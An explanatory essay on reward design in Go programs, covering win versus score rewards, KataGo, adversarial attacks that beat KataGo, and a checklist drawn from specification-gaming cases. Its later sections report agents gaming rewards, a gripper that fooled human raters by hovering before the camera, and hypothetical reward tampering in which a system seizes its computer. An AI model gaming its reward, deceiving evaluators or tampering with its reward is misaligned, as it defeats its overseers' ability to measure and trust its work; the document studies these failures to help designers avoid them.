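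Both findings could be correct, because each measure has a weakness. Suppose a program simulates 100 games after a move and loses 95 of them by 2.5 points. In the other five, the opponent, which plays randomly, fails to save a large group, and the program wins by 69.5. The average score is +1.1, which suggests a good move, but a competent opponent would save the group. The move's win rate is 5%, because a win counts the same whatever its margin.

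The weakness of counting wins appears in one-sided positions. Suppose one move wins 99.6% of 10,000 simulations and another wins 99.5%. The random error in each figure is about 0.07 percentage points, so the win rates barely distinguish the two moves. Chaslot and colleagues put the standard deviation of a simulated 9×9 score below 40 points, so the error in an average over 10,000 games is at most 0.4 points. If the second move typically scores five points less than the first, the average scores show the difference clearly. Which weakness matters more depends on how realistic the simulations are, how many the program can run, and how often one-sided positions arise. Those conditions could easily have differed between Mango and Crazy Stone, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

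### Changing the komi in the calculations

One-sided positions are especially common in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones. A program that starts with the extra stones may win nearly every simulation whatever it plays. Baudiš (2011) describes how this leads Monte Carlo tree search to play unstable and unreasonable moves, and compares several ways of correcting this with dynamic komi, in which the program adjusts the final score of each simulation by some number of points before deciding who won.

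If Black is about 30 points ahead, the program can give White 30 extra points in the simulations. Black then wins a simulation only by finishing more than 30 points ahead. Two moves that both won over 99% of simulations might now win 55% and 45%, a difference the search can detect. The reward for each simulation is still +1 or −1, but the score needed to win has changed.

The adjustment can again make the program risk a win for a larger margin, as a margin reward does. Suppose one of Black's moves secures a 20-point win and another wins by 35 points half the time but loses the rest. With 30 extra points for White, the secure move loses every simulation and the riskier one wins half, so the program chooses the riskier move in a game it had already won. A smaller adjustment would avoid this mistake but make the moves harder to tell apart. Nakamura and Ishida (2015), in *Finding Optimal Variations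 using Difference Games in MCTS*, still listed poor endgame play in nearly won positions as a defect of strong programs and judged dynamic komi an incomplete solution.

A network like AlphaGo's, trained at a single komi, can't say who would win at another. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, solved this by training a network to predict how the chance of winning changes with the komi. They model the chance of winning with *x* bonus points as an S-shaped curve:

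W(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−β(d + x)</sup>)

Here *d* is the predicted margin after the normal komi, and β sets the steepness of the curve. A high β means the network is confident in its predicted margin. If the program is predicted to win by 10 points and β is 0.5, its chance of winning is 99.3%, and giving away a point lowers this only to 98.9%. If it instead had to win by more than 10 points, its chance would be 50%, and giving away a point would lower that to 38%.

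SAI learned the curve only from wins and losses. It played games at many komi, and about a third of its training games branched off from the middle of earlier ones. In each branch, the software reset the komi so that the position looked even. The network learns more about where the curve should be from the result of a balanced game than from that of a lopsided one. In earlier experiments on a 7×7 board, the predicted margin was typically within half a point of the true one in positions at or near the end of the game. Morandin and colleagues could not reach this accuracy without the branched games.

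During play, SAI can use the curve to pursue a larger win. In the simplest version, a setting called λ determines how far the program moves its estimated chance of winning towards 50%. With λ at zero, it plays only to win. With λ at 0.5 in the position above, it plays as if the komi were set so that its chance was about 75%, which means it tries to win by about 8 points. With λ at 1, it treats every position as even and tries to take every point. Morandin and colleagues also average the curve over a range of komi, which makes the program less dependent on a single target.

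On the 9×9 board, SAI beat a professional player, and also a professional-level player despite giving away six extra points. Its training therefore made it a very strong player that could also play for points, without ever using the margin as a reward.

### Leela Zero Score

Go programmers had long claimed that an AlphaGo-style program would not learn well if it were rewarded for its score instead of for winning. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, found no published evidence for this and tested it themselves. They started from Leela Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaGo Zero, and moved it to a 9×9 board with a komi of 7.5. The network learned to predict the final score difference, divided by 81, instead of the win or loss, and the search chose moves by expected score. The researchers also removed resignation, because a player who has clearly won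 or lost can still gain points.

Each training cycle produced 2,000 self-play games and a new network. The new network then played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it only if it won at least 55%. Networks were therefore still selected for winning, although each was trained to maximise its score. As progress slowed, the researchers enlarged the network and had the search examine more positions per move. They had planned to stop after 40 cycles without a replacement, which happened after 1.4 million games.

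The best network then played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, and lost 14. In ten of the games, the search made 400 visits to positions in its tree for each move, and in the other five it made 20,000. The network's only win came in one of those five.

Pasqualini and colleagues describe the program's style as direct and aggressive. It didn't seem to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later, or to account for such sacrifices by its opponent. Several times it reached a clear advantage but failed to win. In balanced positions, it repeatedly played to increase its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost the game as a result.

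The researchers also measured the program's strength against a set of SAI networks. Its best version won 98.5% of its games against a SAI network rated at about 2,000 on the Elo scale, 48% against one rated about 3,000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3,500. For most of its training, the program stayed about 1,500 points behind SAI networks that had trained for a similar number of games. A gap of 400 Elo points means the stronger player should win about ten games for every one it loses. Pasqualini and colleagues calculate that a program 1,500 points weaker than its opponent would win fewer than one game in 5,000.

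A margin reward would be expected to produce this overreaching, since move B above is the same kind of gamble. But the reward could only justify those attacks if they raised the expected margin, and the attacks against Metta ended in defeat. The network may have estimated the odds correctly, with a few large wins making up for frequent losses, or its estimates may have been wrong. The published evaluation gives the number of wins but not the average margin, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Only the first would be specification gaming, because a program that loses and also scores badly achieves neither the designers' goal nor a high reward. The game records are public, so someone could compare the network's predicted margins with the actual ones.

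The comparison with SAI has a different problem, because the programs differed in more than their reward. SAI trained at many komi values and branched new games from the middle of earlier ones, while Leela Zero Score always used a komi of 7.5. SAI's network also received information about illegal moves and groups with one liberty, which the original Leela Zero did not use. In the SAI run used for comparison, each new network replaced the old one without having to win a match. Any of these differences could account for part of the 1,500 points. A fairer control would be a second Leela Zero trained on wins, with the same board and settings.

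Dividing the score by 81 may itself have weakened the program. Its search, like AlphaGo's, adds an exploration bonus to each move's average value. On the new scale, a two-point mistake changes the value by only 0.025, even when those two points decide the game. If the bonus stayed at a size suited to win rates, it could outweigh such differences, and the search would give the network weaker guidance about which moves to prefer. Pasqualini and colleagues say they scaled the score to keep changes to the search code small, and they describe no adjustment to the bonus. Nobody has tested this explanation, but if it is right, some of the weakness came from the implementation rather than the reward.

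The experiment is also a single training run on a small board. Training well on points might require a larger network, a different scaling or more games, and the full board offers more points to gain and more time to recover from an overambitious attack. The run does show that simply replacing wins with points in an otherwise successful design can produce a player that gets stuck far below the strength others have reached.

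### A small reward for points in KataGo

KataGo, a strong open-source program, combines the two rewards. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives two reasons for including the score: to make the program more useful to people analysing their games, and to improve its play in handicap games. KataGo's search maximises the sum of a win reward and a score reward. For a final margin *x*, the sum is:

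u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *b* is the width of the board and *c* sets the weight of the score, which Wu started at 0.5 and lowered to 0.4 after two days of training. The arctangent rises steeply near zero and then levels off, so the score reward always stays between −*c* and +*c*. With *c* at 0.5, *x*₀ at zero and a full-size board, the total is:

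| Final margin | Total reward |
|---|---|
| −20.5 | −1.26 |
| −0.5 | −1.01 |
| +0.5 | +1.01 |
| +10.5 | +1.16 |
| +20.5 | +1.26 |
| +60.5 | +1.40 |

Turning a half-point loss into a half-point win adds about 2. Winning by another 20 points adds only 0.25, and the 40 points after that add 0.14. With these values, move A from the start of the section is worth 0.81 and move B −0.12, so KataGo would pick A, as would a program rewarded for winning.

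The score can still change the decision when the risk is small. Suppose the program can win by half a point for certain, or take a gamble that wins by 20.5 points or loses by half a point. A program rewarded only for winning would never gamble, while one rewarded by the margin would gamble if its chance of winning were above 5%. With the rewards in the table, the program would gamble only if that chance were above 89%. Designers who combine the rewards this way therefore accept some losses in exchange for larger wins, and *c* controls how many losses they accept.

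At the start of each search, Wu sets *x*₀ to the margin that the network currently predicts, which puts the steepest part of the curve there. If *x*₀ stayed at zero, an extra point would be worth less than a third as much when the program is 30 points ahead as in an even game. Moving the curve makes points near the predicted margin equally valuable in both positions. It also gives the program an incentive to keep playing sensible endgame moves after the winner is clear, which AlphaGo's reward did not. Because the curve levels off, an unlikely 60-point win does not dominate the average.

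KataGo became very strong with this reward. Wu tested it in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of DeepMind's method, and KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games. A small score reward is therefore compatible with strong play, but Wu did not train an otherwise identical version without it, so these results don't show whether the reward helped or hurt.

### Predicting territory without maximising it

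KataGo also uses territory as a prediction target. During training, its network predicts the final margin and which player will own each point when the game ends, and the training algorithm penalises wrong predictions. A network that correctly predicts it will lose a corner gets a lower penalty than one that wrongly predicts it will keep the corner, so the ownership prediction creates no incentive to take more territory.

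Predicting ownership speeds up learning because a win or loss carries very little information. If the network misjudges a group in one corner and loses the game, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible. The ownership prediction will be badly wrong in that corner and roughly right elsewhere, so the correction affects the part of the evaluation that caused the mistake. Wu suggests more generally that when an outcome is made up of smaller outcomes, training a network to predict those as well is likely to help.

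Wu measured the effect by training versions of KataGo with one component removed at a time, for about two days each. Without the ownership and score predictions, the program reached a rating of 1139, compared with 1329 for the full version after the same amount of computation. The full version reached 1139 with about 61% of the computation. Of the six components tested, these predictions had the largest effect, slightly ahead of a change to the network that let it take account of the whole board.

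KataGo's score reward, however, relies on the network's score predictions, and Wu doesn't explain what happened to that reward in the version trained without them. Removing the predictions may therefore have changed what the search maximised as well as what the network learned. The result still fits with the earlier one from Schraudolph and colleagues, whose network also learned much faster when it predicted each point separately. Both experiments changed more than one thing, but the programs were very different, and the reason for the improvement is easy to understand.

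Designers can have a Go program learn from territory without rewarding it for taking territory. They can train it to predict who will own each part of the board at the end of the game, and have it choose moves by the predicted chance of winning. If the ownership predictions are poor, the program may play worse, but it has no incentive to sacrifice a win for more points, as it would if it were rewarded for territory during the game.

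### Rewarding a language model for agreeing with KataGo

Researchers have since used KataGo to grade other systems. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, used it to train LoGos, a language model that reads the moves of a game as text, reasons about the position in words and proposes the next move. They first trained the model on examples that included about 10 million positions annotated by KataGo. Then they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model based on how well its answer matched KataGo's analysis.

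The reward starts at 1 if the model picks KataGo's top move, 0.8 if it picks the second or third, and 0.6 if it picks one ranked fourth to tenth. The model must also estimate the chance of winning after its move, and it loses up to 0.1 if the estimate differs from KataGo's. For a move other than the top one, it loses up to another 0.2 depending on how much worse KataGo rates it. A correctly formatted answer with a move outside the top ten gets 0.1, and a badly formatted answer gets nothing.

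Suppose KataGo gives its top move a 52% chance of winning and its second choice 50%. If the model picks the second move and estimates its chance at 55%, it loses about 0.03 for the wrong estimate and another 0.03 for the weaker move. Its reward is then 0.73. The reward doesn't depend on territory or on who wins an actual game.

The smaller of the two LoGos models chose one of KataGo's candidate moves in 88.1% of 1,000 test positions. The best general language model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 34.3%, and a specialised network that imitates human beginners did so in 67.4%. This test measures almost the same thing as the reward, so it mainly shows that the model learned what it was rewarded for. Ma and colleagues also had LoGos play whole games against language models and specialised Go programs, and judged its strength comparable to that of human professionals. Those games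 are better evidence that training the model to agree with KataGo also taught it to win.

Agreement is a good proxy here because KataGo's preferred moves usually win, but the reward treats some equally good moves differently. If KataGo rates two moves at 99.90% and 99.89%, the model loses at least 0.2 for choosing the second, twice the largest penalty for misjudging its chance of winning. Near the end of a decided game, when many moves win, a difference that small may be only noise in KataGo's search. The model would also lose reward for finding a strong move that KataGo had missed. A system trained on this reward alone has little incentive to become better than its grader, whereas AlphaGo could get more reward by finding winning moves that its human teachers would not have played.

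## Turning the rules of Go into a reward a computer can calculate

A reward for winning is only usable if software can tell who won. At the end of most human games, the board alone doesn't settle this, because it still holds stones that their owner could not save if play continued. Go players call these stones dead. According to lecture notes from the University of Alberta, people usually stop once they agree which stones would die, then remove them and count what remains. If players on the Go server KGS disagree under Chinese rules, they resume play until the position is settled. Under Japanese rules, they must accept the judgement of a neutral third player.

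When a program plays millions of games against itself, nobody is there to judge which stones are dead. Designers commonly score the games with a rule that requires no judgement. They could use a second program to judge the stones instead, but its mistakes would then become part of the reward.

### Counting without agreement

John Tromp's *The game of Go* (2014) sets out such a rule, known as Tromp–Taylor scoring after Tromp and Bill Taylor. The software counts as follows:

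1. The game ends after two passes in a row, and every stone stays where it is.
2. Each player gets one point for each of their stones on the board.
3. From each empty point, the software follows every path of neighbouring empty points until it meets a stone. If all the stones it meets are black, the point counts for Black, and if all are white, for White. If it meets both colours, the point counts for nobody.
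4. The software adds any komi to White's total, and the higher total wins.

These rules have no concept of dead stones, so a player who wants credit for killing a stone has to capture it before the game ends. Tromp adds an optional shortcut for human players, who can agree on which stones to remove after two passes. Four passes end the game as it stands. AlphaGo Zero used Tromp–Taylor scoring in its self-play games, according to 2024 slides from Rose-Hulman, an American engineering college.

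The 5×5 position below shows how much one dead stone can matter. B and W are black and white stones, dots are empty points, and White receives a komi of 2.5.

```
    a b c d e
5   . . B W .
4   . . B W .
3   B B B W .
2   . W B W .
1   . . B W .
```

The white stone at b2 is dead. White can't build a living group in that corner, and Black can capture the stone by playing a2 and b1. Two human players would remove it and give Black the whole left side. If both players pass now, Tromp–Taylor scoring leaves it on the board. The three empty points around it touch both colours, so they count for neither player.

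| | Dead stone removed | Dead stone left on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Black's stones | 7 | 7 |
| Empty points counted for Black | 8 | 4 |
| White's stones | 5 | 6 |
| Empty points counted for White | 5 | 5 |
| Black's margin after komi | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Black's reward | +1 | −1 |

The stone takes four points from Black and gives White one, which reverses the result. Black can avoid this by capturing the stone before the game is scored, and under area scoring the extra moves don't lower its score. A program trained with this reward should therefore keep playing after two people would have stopped.

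### What the programmer still has to decide

A game may never reach two consecutive passes, especially early in training when a program plays almost at random. AlphaGo Zero's games therefore also ended if they reached 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board. KataGo can end a self-play game sooner, when every point belongs to a group that is "pass-alive" or to territory that such groups enclose. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row.

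KataGo also modifies Tromp–Taylor scoring so that players don't have to capture dead stones inside pass-alive territory. An algorithm can check this condition exactly, so the change brings the count closer to human practice without human judgment. It would not help Black in the 5×5 position, though, because the test assumes that Black never replies. White could then capture every black stone with five moves in a row, at a2, b1, a4, b4 and b5, although a sensible player would prevent this in a real game.

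The programmer must also prevent endless repetition. The ordinary ko rule, or simple ko, does not stop longer cycles. Tromp–Taylor rules use positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. A variant, situational superko, forbids this only if the same player would be next to move. The rules people play by are also unclear on repetition. A post in the forum thread *KataGo planned rules* (2019) quotes the 2002 Chinese rules, under which whole-board repetition should in principle be prohibited. But according to KataGo's rules page, Chinese tournaments normally use only simple ko. KataGo also supports simple ko, under which it can end a repeating game with "no result". A designer would need a third reward value for that outcome.

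Japanese counting is harder to automate. A player who fills in their own territory to capture a dead stone loses points, and human players avoid this loss by agreeing that the stone is dead. In *KataGo planned rules*, KataGo's developer David Wu, who posts as lightvector, wanted a version in which the players' actual moves settle everything, with no hypothetical play and no return to an earlier position. KataGo therefore adds two cleanup phases after the main game. The first changes the ko rules, and the second also gives players a point for each move they make, so capturing dead stones no longer loses them points.

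Resignation saves computing time, but it replaces the game's result with the program's own prediction. If a program resigns whenever it estimates its chance of winning at under 5%, it may give up games it could have won. Those games count as losses in training, so the program gets no evidence that its estimate was wrong. Wu had KataGo play its training games to the end, which also made it possible to calculate the final score and who owned each point. To save time, KataGo searches less once one side's estimated chance has stayed below 5% for five turns, and it keeps fewer of those positions for training (28% of them when the estimated chance is 1%).

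Wu trained KataGo on games that varied randomly in board size, komi, the superko rule and whether self-capture was legal, and included the current settings in the network's input. Later versions also switched between area and territory scoring. One network can therefore learn that the same position is won under one rule and lost under another. However, each rule set gets only a share of the training games.

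### Beating KataGo by getting it to pass

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

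The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, which is about as strong as a weak professional. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo surrounded those stones but passed before capturing them, and the adversary also passed, which ended the game. As in the smaller 5×5 position, the adversary's corner counted, but most of KataGo's area did not, because it still contained the adversary's stones.

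In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge on their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the prediction was right in a way, since KataGo could easily have captured most of the stones.

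A little search stopped the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, meaning it examined roughly 8 positions before each move, the adversary still won 87.8% of games if it modelled KataGo's search accurately. The adversary's win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and the attack no longer worked at 32.

### Whose rules count?

Many Go players thought this result proved nothing. In a LessWrong discussion, *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, one commenter argued that KataGo would have won under the rules people use and had lost only on a technicality. The commenter also suggested that KataGo deserved credit for behaving as human players would want, even when this made it lose under the computer's scoring. Another compared the experiment to announcing that five stones in a row wins and then beating KataGo under that rule.

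Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under rules it was trained on. They had switched off its optional features for passing more readily against people, and its network received the rules in use as input. One of them added in the discussion that no area-scoring rule KataGo had supported would have scored these games as wins for KataGo, because the groups around its large area were not pass-alive. The effect of search also supports the reply. With a few more visits, KataGo's search evaluates the result of both sides passing, and KataGo plays on, which suggests that the software was applying the right rule and the error was in the network's initial output.

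Several commenters changed their minds after working through the definitions. One of them still reasonably objected that such positions may be so rare in self-play that the network had little chance to learn about them, and that almost nobody uses KataGo with so little search.

The dispute over KataGo's pass is partly about the intended goal. The pass was a blunder if the goal is to win under the stated rules, but sensible if the goal is to play as people do, in which case the scoring rule was a poor proxy. KataGo was not gaming its reward in either case, because it received the reward for a loss. The adversary's behaviour is closer to specification gaming, because it received the reward for a win in games that most players would say it lost, although it did what its designers wanted by finding this kind of weakness.

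### Beating KataGo by capturing its stones

To address the dispute over rules, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,600 of its evaluation games. But the patch could also force KataGo to make bad moves. In some standoffs, whichever player moves first loses stones, so both should pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, but the patched version had to move, which would let White win by 25.5.

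They then trained a second adversary against the patched program. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. These stones really do come off the board, so the win doesn't depend on how anyone counts dead stones. It also worked against KataGo without the patch, and much more search did not prevent it:

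| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary that relies on passing | Adversary that captures a ring |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 99.9% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | not reported |
| 4,096 | no longer works | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no longer works | 82% |
| 10 million | no longer works | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but they leave little doubt that the weakness persists under heavy search. Training this adversary also took much more computation, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

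Human amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from its game records and won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo program on KGS. The researcher also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, and a professional with that advantage would expect to beat anyone.

In these games, KataGo's reward matched what people mean by winning, and KataGo was still playing to win. It lost because its network had not learned to judge correctly whether the ring could survive. The network usually gave KataGo a winning chance above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A more accurate scoring rule would not have helped, because a captured ring is removed from the board under every rule set.

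Self-play probably explains why training did not correct the mistake. When both players misjudge a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so the final result does not reveal the error. Even with a correct reward, a program can learn only about positions that its training games reach.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

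Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a program that resists an old attack may still lose to a new one. KataGo's developers had kept training it on hand-made positions and had added more examples. A new adversary using a larger, more elongated ring still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

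Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It got KataGo to give up two stones where it would normally capture one back. Superko forbade the recapture because it would have repeated an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. KataGo had trained with superko, and its network received a marker on every move the rule made illegal, so this was not another dispute about rules. Tseng and colleagues add that giving up the stones would not have helped KataGo even without superko.

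For their second defence, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, about 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were ordinary self-play. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits, though its training used less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence did make it harder for attacks trained with little computation to succeed when KataGo searches more.

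For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a ring that spans a large area. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause, and they consider self-play a likely remaining one.

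*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games from the original ring attack, it reduced the attack's estimated success from 70.44% to 23.91%. But both networks in the comparison learned from human games rather than self-play, and the test used recorded games instead of a new adversary. KataGo's first defence also looked good against the attack it was built to stop, so this result doesn't show that the mixed network would resist a new one.

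Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. They suggest that a large enough collection of different attacks might eventually make a Go program secure. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find them. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

Ordinary matches between strong programs don't reveal this kind of weakness, and the problem is not limited to Go. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes experiments with programs that play the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when they faced an opponent trained to exploit them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers trained only one such opponent per defence.

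## Checking whether a task has a score as clean as Go's

When the second adversary captured a ring of KataGo's stones, KataGo had played badly and the score correctly showed a loss. Designers working on other tasks can rarely trust their score that far. Go's result is reliable because of six properties:

1. The result defines the goal. A player who wants to win wants exactly what the score measures.
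2. Software can compute the result from the final position.
3. A player can affect the result only by making legal moves.
4. Training and use share the same rules.
5. Games are cheap to repeat.
6. An opponent punishes mistakes.

A designer can check a new task against this list before training. Some missing properties make gaming possible, while others slow training or leave weaknesses undiscovered.

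### A boat race that the agent never finished

Most people who play the video game Coast Runners think the goal is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, and players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that its researchers assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

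The trained agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared some time after each hit. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they came back, and did not finish the race. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI doesn't say how many people it compared the agent with, or how good they were, so the 20% is only a rough guide. It matters more that the agent scored higher than it could have by completing the course normally. A perfect racer would have ranked below it on the benchmark, and more training on the same score would have given the agent no reason to start racing.

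Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as an extra reward to help the agent learn, but OpenAI describes them as the game's own scoring system. In OpenAI's account, the researchers took the faulty rule from the game, whose makers had presumably chosen it to make the race more fun. It worked well enough for people who were already trying to finish.

Krakovna and colleagues mention that extra rewards don't change which behaviour is best if they are "potential-based". In a simple version, the designer gives every position a number, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards each change in that number. A boat that moves from 300 metres to 340 and then circles back to 300 gets +40 and −40, so it gains nothing from the loop. The points for hitting targets in Coast Runners didn't cancel out, so the boat could collect them again on every lap of the lagoon.

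Whether a task is a game is an unreliable guide to how clean its reward is. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led AlphaGo, contrasts simulated problems that have "singular, precisely defined rewards" with open-ended real ones. Coast Runners was a simulated problem with a single, precise reward, but that reward was wrong for the goal. Some tasks outside games have better rewards, such as writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

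A practical test is to look for two outcomes where the designer would prefer the one with the lower score. Such a pair is easy to find in CoastRunners. A boat that circles in the lagoon hitting targets outscores one that wins the race after hitting only a few, but the designer would prefer the boat that wins. Go has no such pair if the designer only wants wins.

### What the grader measures and what it can see

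A reward can be measured accurately and still measure the wrong thing, as with the Lego arm that flipped the red block. The arm was rewarded for the height of the block's bottom face. If the two blocks are the same height, flipping the red one raises that face as high as stacking it on the other would, so both earn the same reward.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification, in which the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the blue block's top face. The flipped block fails the first condition. They warn that conditions are easy to miss. Even this version depends on what "line up" means. If the software checked only the heights of the two faces, the arm could rest the red block on some other object of the right height instead of the blue one.

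The measurement can also fail. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated gripper that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged its behaviour from video, and a program learned a reward from their judgements. The gripper learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be grasping the object. The judges had the right goal and would have marked the gripper down if they had seen the scene from the side.

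The example comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which raters compared two short clips and picked the better one. For a set of other simulated robots, their instructions were to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This is sensible because it stops raters from guessing, but it also means that events the camera misses can't affect the reward. The equivalent in Go would be to ask a spectator which side looks stronger instead of counting the board.

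*Robotic Grasping using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a reward closer to the territory count in Go. A grasp succeeds if the gripper is holding an object above a certain height when the episode ends. The robot also loses 0.025 for each time step before the end, so it loses 0.5 over 20 steps and 0.25 over ten. Hovering in front of a camera would earn nothing here, because the object would still be on the table.

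Even this reward doesn't account for damage done during the task. The result of a Go game depends only on the final position, but a robot can knock over a glass while lifting a cup to the required height and still get the same reward as for a careful lift. A designer who scores only the end of a task should therefore ask what damage could occur before then.

### Acting outside the task

A Go program's only outputs are a point on the board, a pass or a resignation. It can't move a stone after playing it, change the komi or edit the software that counts the score. Designers of other systems often assume, without checking, that their agent can't tamper with its score either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that this assumption holds in a sealed simulator but fails for an agent that acts in the real world, where the reward is stored on a computer or depends on what people want.

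Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that directs traffic and is supposed to satisfy its users' preferences. It could raise its reward by giving drivers better directions, or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach, so that their preferences become easier to satisfy. It might also exploit bugs or security holes in the routing software that its designers never thought about. In the most extreme version, a very advanced system takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. The researchers call this kind of interference reward tampering.

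These are thought experiments, so they can't show how likely tampering is. But a designer can use them to list every way the system's actions could reach the measuring device, the people who give feedback or the computer that stores the result. If a Go program can output only moves, that list is empty.

### Simulators, real trials and opponents

A Go board in software follows the same rules as a wooden one, so a program that learns in simulation has learned the real game. Where the rules did differ, as with an unfamiliar komi, the designers could specify the difference. A simulator of the physical world only approximates it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which was possible only because of how the simulator handled physics.

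OpenAI's post on Coast Runners suggests that a system could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games, most of which reward finishing the race. But OpenAI warns that an agent trained on games where driving off the road carries a small penalty might conclude that doing so matters little in a more dangerous setting.

Sutton argues for learning in the world itself. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a summary of an interview with Sutton and the researcher Khurram Javed, presents their "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. If they are right, no simulator will match the real world as exactly as a software Go board matches a wooden one.

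Learning in the real world is slow, though. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 per second. A robot that needed 30 seconds per attempt would have to work continuously for more than four and a half years to make that many attempts. Silver and Sutton make the same point about medicine, where a new drug still needs trials that can't be completed overnight.

*OHP-RL* (2026) describes training a real robot arm to press a bell, push a ball or move a sandbag, with a reward that records only success or failure. A person can take over the controls during an attempt, and the training method uses these interventions and the person's preferences as guidance. The success signal is nearly as simple as a Go result, but the researchers add human help because an arm can't discover everything from millions of failed attempts.

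A task that is easy to repeat can still be gamed, and a program that can try many strategies is more likely to find a loophole such as the lagoon with three targets. But easy repetition also makes it easier for the designer to test the task, correct a faulty reward and try again.

An opponent also helps by exposing bad habits. In Go, a player who leaves a group undefended will usually lose it. Nothing in the Lego task stopped the arm from flipping the block, and the other boats in Coast Runners did not stop the agent from circling. But an opponent punishes only moves that lose reward. If the scoring software mistakenly gave 20 extra points for holding one corner, both sides in self-play would learn to fight over that corner. The ring attack on KataGo shows another limit, which is that an opponent won't punish a blind spot it shares.

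By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and from other researchers. The collection is good evidence that rewards fail in many different ways, and a designer can use it to find questions to ask about a new reward. It can't show how often rewards fail or how likely a new one is to be faulty, because people send in the surprising cases and nobody counts the systems that did what their designers wanted.

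### Working through a Spanish tutor

Suppose a school wants a program that teaches Spanish. The goal is for students to be able to hold a conversation, and still be able to a year later. The designers plan to reward the program according to students' marks in an end-of-term vocabulary exam, which tests 50 words from a list of 2,000.

They first ask whether the result defines the goal. It doesn't, because a student can know many words and still be unable to hold a conversation, but the size of the problem depends on the exam. The table compares two ways of teaching, assuming that students remember everything they learn and can't guess the rest.

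| What the tutor teaches | Words learned | Expected marks if the exam never changes | Expected marks if each exam draws 50 new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words from across the list | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the 50 words from last term's exam | 50 | 50 | 1.25 |

With a fixed exam, the tutor gets five times the reward for teaching an eighth as many words. Drawing new exam words each term removes that incentive. The exam still doesn't reward conversation, so the designers would need to add a speaking test to cover the rest of the goal.

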